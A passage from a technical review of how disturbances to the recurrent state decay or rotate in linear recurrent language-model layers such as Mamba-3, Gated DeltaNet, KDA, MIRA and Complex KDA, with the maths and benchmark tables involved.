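| 3 | 43.58 | 35.56 |
| 5 | 43.46 | 33.46 |
| 7 | 43.88 | 18.45 |
| 8 | 44.14 | 0.15 |

At scales of 8 and above, the state stays finite but the model can no longer solve any of the problems, so the absence of overflow is poor evidence that the model still works. The problems do not depend on the preceding text, so the good scores at low scales show that the model still works after 100 million tokens, but not whether it remembers any of them.

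The limit also makes the fading of a disturbance in a single layer depend on the state it was added to, whereas until now it depended only on the text. The tanh multiplies a small disturbance to an entry $x$ by $1/\cosh^2(x/\tau)$. At a scale of 3, $\tau$ starts training at about 3.1. Each application of the tanh then leaves 99.9% of a disturbance to an entry of size 0.1, but only 0.6% of a disturbance to an entry of size 10. A disturbance to the largest entries would therefore mostly vanish within 16 tokens, whatever the eigenvalues are.

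Gated DeltaNet-2's failure matters more in practice because it can happen at the length on which the model trains. The RWKV-7 model failed only after thousands of times its training length, and Lin and colleagues tested only one small model. Peng and colleagues had already found a milder problem in RWKV-7 models trained on their largest dataset, whose prediction errors began to rise beyond about 10,000 tokens. They suspect that the models had adapted too closely to the training length, and further training on long texts fixed the problem.

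### Models that use these layers

Several models with published weights use a delta rule. Peng and colleagues released seven RWKV-7 models with 0.1 to 2.9 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot AI introduced KDA in Kimi Linear (2025). The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also uses KDA, with three KDA layers for every layer of full attention.

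The developers of that last model compared the two gated designs before choosing. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and improved mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. In models with 350 million parameters, Cerruti and colleagues also got their lowest loss with KDA, while Gated DeltaNet trained fastest. *Complex KDA* (2026) explores ways to make KDA's transition more expressive.

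An edit to the recurrent state of a Gated DeltaNet or KDA layer therefore never grows within that layer, provided the text stays the same. The gates set an upper limit on how long the edit lasts. How much sooner it disappears depends on the keys that follow. These are not in the published weights, so, as with Mamba's step sizes, one has to run the model on the text and record them.

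## Oscillating and purely decaying modes in Mamba-3 and later models

Mamba, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and KDA have only real eigenvalues between 0 and 1. S4D used complex eigenvalues with a wide spread of frequencies, but Gu and Dao dropped them because they did not help on text. Several designs in 2026 used them again. A complex eigenvalue makes a disturbance rotate between two coordinates while it shrinks, so the disturbance may not show up in an output that depends on only one of them.

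Take a transition that shrinks the state by 1% and turns it by 9 degrees at every token:

$$\bar A = 0.99\begin{pmatrix}\cos 9^\circ & -\sin 9^\circ\\ \sin 9^\circ & \cos 9^\circ\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $0.978 \pm 0.155i$, with absolute value 0.99. A disturbance that adds 1 to the first coordinate develops as follows:

| Tokens | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
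| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 20 | −0.818 | 0 | 0.818 |
| 30 | 0 | −0.740 | 0.740 |
| 40 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.669 |

If $C$ reads only the first coordinate, the output shows no difference 10 tokens later, although 90% of the disturbance remains in the state. Averaging the output over time makes this worse, because the positive and negative halves of the turn almost cancel, and the average difference over the first 40 tokens is less than 0.01. Experimenters should therefore measure the norm of the disturbance, or at least read both coordinates.

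### How Mamba-3 computes its rotations

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, gave each head one decay factor $\alpha_t$, as in Mamba-2, and grouped its state entries into pairs that rotate. At token $t$, pair $i$ turns by the angle $\Delta_t\theta_{t,i}$, which the model computes from the token. For a disturbance added at token $s$, the factors multiply and the angles add up:

$$\delta_{i,t} = \left(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\alpha_r\right) R\!\left(\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\theta_{r,i}\right)\delta_{i,s}$$

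Here $R(\phi)$ is the matrix that rotates a pair by the angle $\phi$. Rotations preserve length, so a disturbance lasts exactly as long as it would in a Mamba-2 head with the same decay factors. Mamba-3 exponentiates the complex eigenvalue exactly, so fast oscillation doesn't slow the decay as it does in S4D under the bilinear rule. Mamba-3 also mixes each token's write with the previous token's, but this affects only inputs.

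The software stores the state in coordinates that rotate with it, and rotates $B_t$ and $C_t$ by the accumulated angle instead of rotating the state. The stored state then needs only the scalar decay, so Mamba-2's fast algorithm still works. Transformers use the same trick, called rotary position embedding (RoPE), to encode positions, but their angles follow a fixed schedule.

This affects anyone who edits the state, because a disturbance to the stored numbers never changes direction while the readout rotates. If an experimenter copies a vector from the stored state at one token and adds it at another, it will be at the wrong angle unless they correct for the rotation accumulated in between.

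### Counting with rotations

Mamba-3 uses a complex state because Mamba-2 failed on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by positive numbers, so it cannot flip the sign of what it stores. A rotating state solves parity by turning 180 degrees at each 1 and staying still at each 0.

Lahoti and colleagues trained small models on sequences of up to 160 symbols and tested them at 256. The scores are scaled so that guessing gets about 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

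| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Mamba-3, fixed angles | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

For parity, the rotation angle has to depend on the input symbol, because a fixed rotation would also turn the state when the input is 0. Parity does not require complex eigenvalues, though, because rotating by 180 degrees is the same as multiplying by −1. A Gated DeltaNet that allows negative eigenvalues therefore also gets a perfect score.

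Counting modulo 3 is a better test because it requires rotation by thirds of a turn. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* reports a score of 95.3 for Mamba-3 on this task and below 1 for Mamba-2. In one pair of state entries, an input of 1 rotated the state by 119.78 degrees and an input of 0 rotated it by 0.21 degrees. In a model trained on parity, the corresponding angles were 179.51 and 0.50 degrees.

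These small errors are themselves lasting disturbances, because nothing in a rotation corrects a wrong angle. On 224 symbols with equally many zeros and ones, the parity errors nearly cancel and leave the state about 1 degree off. On 224 zeros they add up to 112 degrees, enough to reverse the answer if the model relied on this pair alone. (This is calculated from the two reported angles.)

### Three kinds of damping

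The same paper, from October 2026, treats each rotating pair as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring with friction:

$$\ddot x + 2a\,\dot x + \omega_0^2\,x = 0, \qquad \lambda_\pm = -a \pm \sqrt{a^2-\omega_0^2}$$

Here $a$ measures the friction, and $\omega_0$ is the frequency at which the weight would swing without friction. A Mamba-3 pair with decay rate $a$ and rotation frequency $\nu$ corresponds to an oscillator with $\omega_0^2 = a^2+\nu^2$. If the pair rotates, $a$ is smaller than $\omega_0$, so the oscillator is underdamped. When $a \ge \omega_0$, the weight returns without swinging. The table gives the slowest decay rate in each regime, with examples calculated for $\omega_0 = 0.1$ per token.

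| Regime | Slowest decay rate | Example | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdamped, $a>\omega_0$ | $a-\sqrt{a^2-\omega_0^2}$ | $a=0.26$, rate 0.02 | 50 tokens |
| Critically damped, $a=\omega_0$ | $\omega_0$ | $a=0.1$, rate 0.1 | 10 tokens |
| Underdamped, $a<\omega_0$ | $a$ | $a=0.02$, rate 0.02 | 50 tokens |

For a given $\omega_0$, critical damping makes disturbances die out fastest in the long run. The overdamped and underdamped examples have the same time constant but differ greatly in how disturbances decay in different directions.

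The overdamped pair has a second mode with a decay rate of 0.5, which loses 99% of its size in about nine tokens. After that, almost any disturbance lies along the slow eigenvector. Disturbances that started in different directions then differ only in size and sign, so no readout can tell them apart by direction. At critical damping, the two eigenvectors coincide. The matrix exponential is $e^{-\omega_0 t}(I+tN)$, where $N$ has rank one. The $tN$ term gradually dominates, so disturbances again end up along a single line, but their deviation from it shrinks only as $1/t$.

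In the underdamped pair, both modes shrink at the same rate. Every disturbance turns by the same angle and shrinks by the same factor, so the angles between disturbances and the ratios of their lengths stay the same. The proof assumes constant coefficients, but for Mamba-3 the result also holds when the coefficients change from token to token, because rotations in the same plane can be applied in any order.

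This geometry is preserved in Mamba-3's own coordinates, but the matrix is non-normal in the oscillator's coordinates, position and velocity. Adding 1 to the velocity in the underdamped example raises the position to 7.6 after 14 tokens, and then the position falls.

### What the damping experiments show

*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* compares versions of Mamba-3 that keep the paired state but restrict its eigenvalues to one regime. The tests use sequences of 224 symbols and the same scaled scores.

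| Version | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdamped | 3.3 | 0.6 | 81.6 |
| Critically damped | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Underdamped | 100.0 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

These layers need complex eigenvalues to count, and pairing state entries is not enough. But this result does not test the theory about directions, because the first two versions have only positive eigenvalues at every token, which already explains why they fail at parity. The overdamped version also does well on modular arithmetic, even though its directions should collapse.

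The experiments also do not test the ranking of decay rates. The theory compares regimes at the same $\omega_0$, whereas the trained versions have eigenvalues $-a\pm\sqrt\kappa$ and learn $a$. At the same $a$, the underdamped and critically damped versions decay equally fast in the long run, and the overdamped version has a mode that decays more slowly than both.

### Rotation in language models

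Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 56.4% on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for Mamba-2 and 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet. A variant called MIMO, which writes and reads several vectors per token, scored 57.6%. Lahoti and colleagues changed several parts of the model at once, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the rotation.

The oscillator paper isolates the effect of rotation by training MIMO models with and without it on 100 billion tokens. In the rotating versions, half of the channels rotate.

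| | 187M, without | 187M, with | 444M, without | 444M, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out training data | 16.32 | 16.18 | 12.68 | 12.60 |
| Average accuracy, short tasks | 43.63 | 43.43 | 50.18 | 51.08 |
| Average score, long documents | 9.76 | 9.53 | 10.61 | 13.22 |

Rotation lowered perplexity slightly at both model sizes but improved results on the tasks only in the larger model. It also lowered perplexity on books of up to 64,000 tokens. The models without rotation stayed stable at that length too, so a model does not need rotation to process text far beyond its training length.

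However, a model trained with rotation depends heavily on it. The next table gives the perplexity of two 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 models on books from PG-19 after changes to their transitions. SISO is the base version.

| Change | SISO, 2,000 tokens | SISO, 64,000 | MIMO, 2,000 | MIMO, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 20.5 |
| Decay rates exchanged between heads | 114.5 | 125.3 | 25.9 | 24.9 |
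| Rotation removed | 68.0 | 851.5 | 197.2 | 309.4 |
| Rotation reversed | 152.3 | 1,526.5 | 74.3 | 73.9 |

Swapping the decay rates in the MIMO model changes how long each head retains a disturbance but raises perplexity by only about a fifth. Removing the rotation raises perplexity far more, even though it doesn't change how long disturbances last. The angle at which the model retrieves stored information evidently matters at least as much for predicting text as how long that information lasts.

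In a more direct test, the model processed almost all of a 64,000-token window normally, and then the experimenters removed the rotation from $B$, from $C$ or from both for the last 100 tokens. In the SISO model, perplexity rose from 20.6 to 250.9 when only $C$ lost its rotation, because the model read the intact accumulated information at the wrong angle. When both lost their rotation, perplexity rose only to 42.8, since recent writes and reads still matched.

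The paper suggests that rotation also keeps the state from growing too large. With a constant input $u$, decay factor $\rho$ and angle $\theta$ per token, the state settles at a length of

$$\frac{|u|}{|1-\rho e^{i\theta}|}$$

With $\rho = 0.99$ and no rotation, the steady response to a constant input is 100 times the input. With a rotation of 9 degrees per token, it is only 6.4 times the input, because successive contributions point in different directions and partly cancel. The time constant for a single disturbance is about 100 tokens in both cases, so a disturbance can last long even when the response to steady inputs is not large.

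Measurements on the trained models only partly agree with this. At 64,000 tokens, removing the rotation from the SISO model raised the average cosine similarity between the old state and the new write from 0.29 to 0.47. But the median state norm across heads grew by only 24%, which seems too little to explain a 41-fold rise in perplexity, though the norm could have grown much more in a few heads.

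### MIRA and the real line

In *MIRA*, Luo, Ullah and colleagues (2026) argue that most recurrent language models cannot represent oscillation. They treat each layer as a digital filter whose poles at each token are the eigenvalues of the transition matrix $\bar A_t$, the values of $z$ where $\det(zI-\bar A_t)=0$. For Mamba, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV versions 4 to 6, they derive real poles between 0 and 1, and they checked these ranges formally with Lean and another automated prover.

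Peng and colleagues' stability theorem showed that RWKV-7's state matrix also has only real eigenvalues, and *Complex KDA* lists no complex pairs for it.

Where the poles lie depends on the choice of coordinates. Luo and colleagues place the poles of RetNet, an earlier recurrent model, between 0.968 and 1, while Lahoti and colleagues describe it as having a complex transition with a constant angle. Both can be right, because RetNet applies its rotation through rotary embeddings outside the recurrence. Mamba-3's stored state would also have only real poles if the rotation were left out in this way, yet its output oscillates.

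A disturbance can also turn when the transition at every token has real eigenvalues, provided the transitions change between tokens. In DeltaNet with $\beta = 1$, erasing along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and then along $(1,0)$ takes a disturbance from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ and then to $(0,0.5)$, turning it by 90 degrees and halving its length. Ten turns of 9 degrees would preserve 88% of its length, but the first erasure already puts every other disturbance in that plane on the same line. Such a model cannot rotate the whole plane in one step while preserving it.

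MIRA's remedy is a lattice, a filter structure in which a signal passes through $K$ stages. Each stage rotates the incoming signal together with one stored value and shrinks both by a factor $r$ of at most 1. A single stage gives a real eigenvalue, while two stages can give a complex pair. With suitable angles and $r$ close to 1, for example, the two stored values evolve approximately by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -0.98\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

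which turns a disturbance by 90 degrees per token and has a time constant of 99 tokens. No stage can enlarge what enters it, so a disturbance never grows on a fixed text. Luo and colleagues call $-1/\ln r$ the characteristic horizon, but it is not the time constant of the assembled layer. In this example it would be practically infinite. As with S4's $\Lambda$, one has to compute the eigenvalues of the full matrix, which Luo and colleagues also do when they track the model during training.

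The first test of the idea used a synthetic signal of 200 steps, produced by a filter with complex poles. One pair of poles produces an oscillation that repeats every four steps and decays with a time constant of 178 steps. MIRA predicted the signal more accurately than Mamba and RWKV-7. The filter also has negative real poles, and Mamba lacks both kinds, so complex poles may not explain the whole difference.

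They then trained language models with about 140 million parameters on contexts of 512 tokens. These are the perplexities on held-out text from the training collection:

| Model | 512 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 27.75 | 25.30 |
| Transformer | 29.96 | 1,510 |
| RWKV-6 | 31.97 | 42.59 |
| RWKV-7 | 32.63 | 30.65 |
| Mamba-2 | 32.02 | $9.5\times10^{11}$ |
| Mamba | 35.93 | $5.7\times10^{21}$ |

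MIRA is clearly ahead here, but Mamba-2 did better on the HellaSwag texts at 512 tokens, with 31.07 against MIRA's 32.50. RWKV-7, which has only real eigenvalues, also stays stable at 64 times its training length. The comparison leaves out Mamba-3, the most obvious rival.

Models with more than one lattice stage also had lower perplexity than a model with a single stage, and Luo and colleagues attribute this difference to complex poles. However, each extra stage adds another set of stored values, so going from one stage to two roughly doubles the state. A larger state usually lowers perplexity by itself. A fairer control would keep two stages and force both eigenvalues to be real.

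### Turning a disturbance without losing it

Complex KDA, from September 2026, gets rotation out of KDA's transition by widening two ranges. The gates may lie between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and $\beta$ between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1:

$$\bar A_t = \left(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$$

At $\beta = 2$ the first factor reverses the component along the key instead of erasing it, which is a reflection. A gate of −1 reflects one coordinate. Two reflections in a plane make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirror lines. With $k = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and gates of −1 and 1, the product is

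$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

a turn of exactly 90 degrees. Both extensions are necessary. With nonnegative gates, or with $\beta$ at most 1, all eigenvalues stay real. If the negative gate is $\alpha$ and the other is 1, any complex pair at $\beta = 2$ has absolute value $\sqrt{-\alpha}$, so the gate also sets how fast the disturbance fades.

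Even with the wider ranges, no step can enlarge a disturbance, for the same reason as in KDA. Compare a Complex KDA step that has gates of −0.98 and 1 with an ordinary KDA step that has gates of 0.98 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, both with the key above. Repeated, either step shrinks its slowest mode by about 1% per token. Ordinary KDA keeps only one direction of the plane and erases the other at once. After 100 steps it retains 26% of a disturbance to the first coordinate, while Complex KDA retains 36% of any disturbance in the plane. (These figures come from the formula, with made-up gates.)

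A later write under the same key therefore no longer guarantees that an earlier edit disappears. The edit disappears at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 2$ it remains at full size with its sign reversed. Someone who checks only whether the original value is still readable under the key could mistake the reversal for erasure or for an effect in the opposite direction.

Each Complex KDA step has at most one complex pair per head, whereas Mamba-3 can rotate many pairs at once. But Mamba-3 always rotates within the same planes, so the order of the rotations does not matter. Complex KDA can change the plane with the key, so a single layer can track the arrangement of three or four objects as they swap places, where the order of the swaps matters. In tests on the three-object and four-object tasks and on continuing periodic audio, the version with both extensions performed best on sequences longer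 than those in training.

On ordinary language, Complex KDA performed about as well as KDA when both had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Both did better than transformers and the other linear recurrent models in the comparison. Complex KDA ran at 96 to 97% of KDA's speed.
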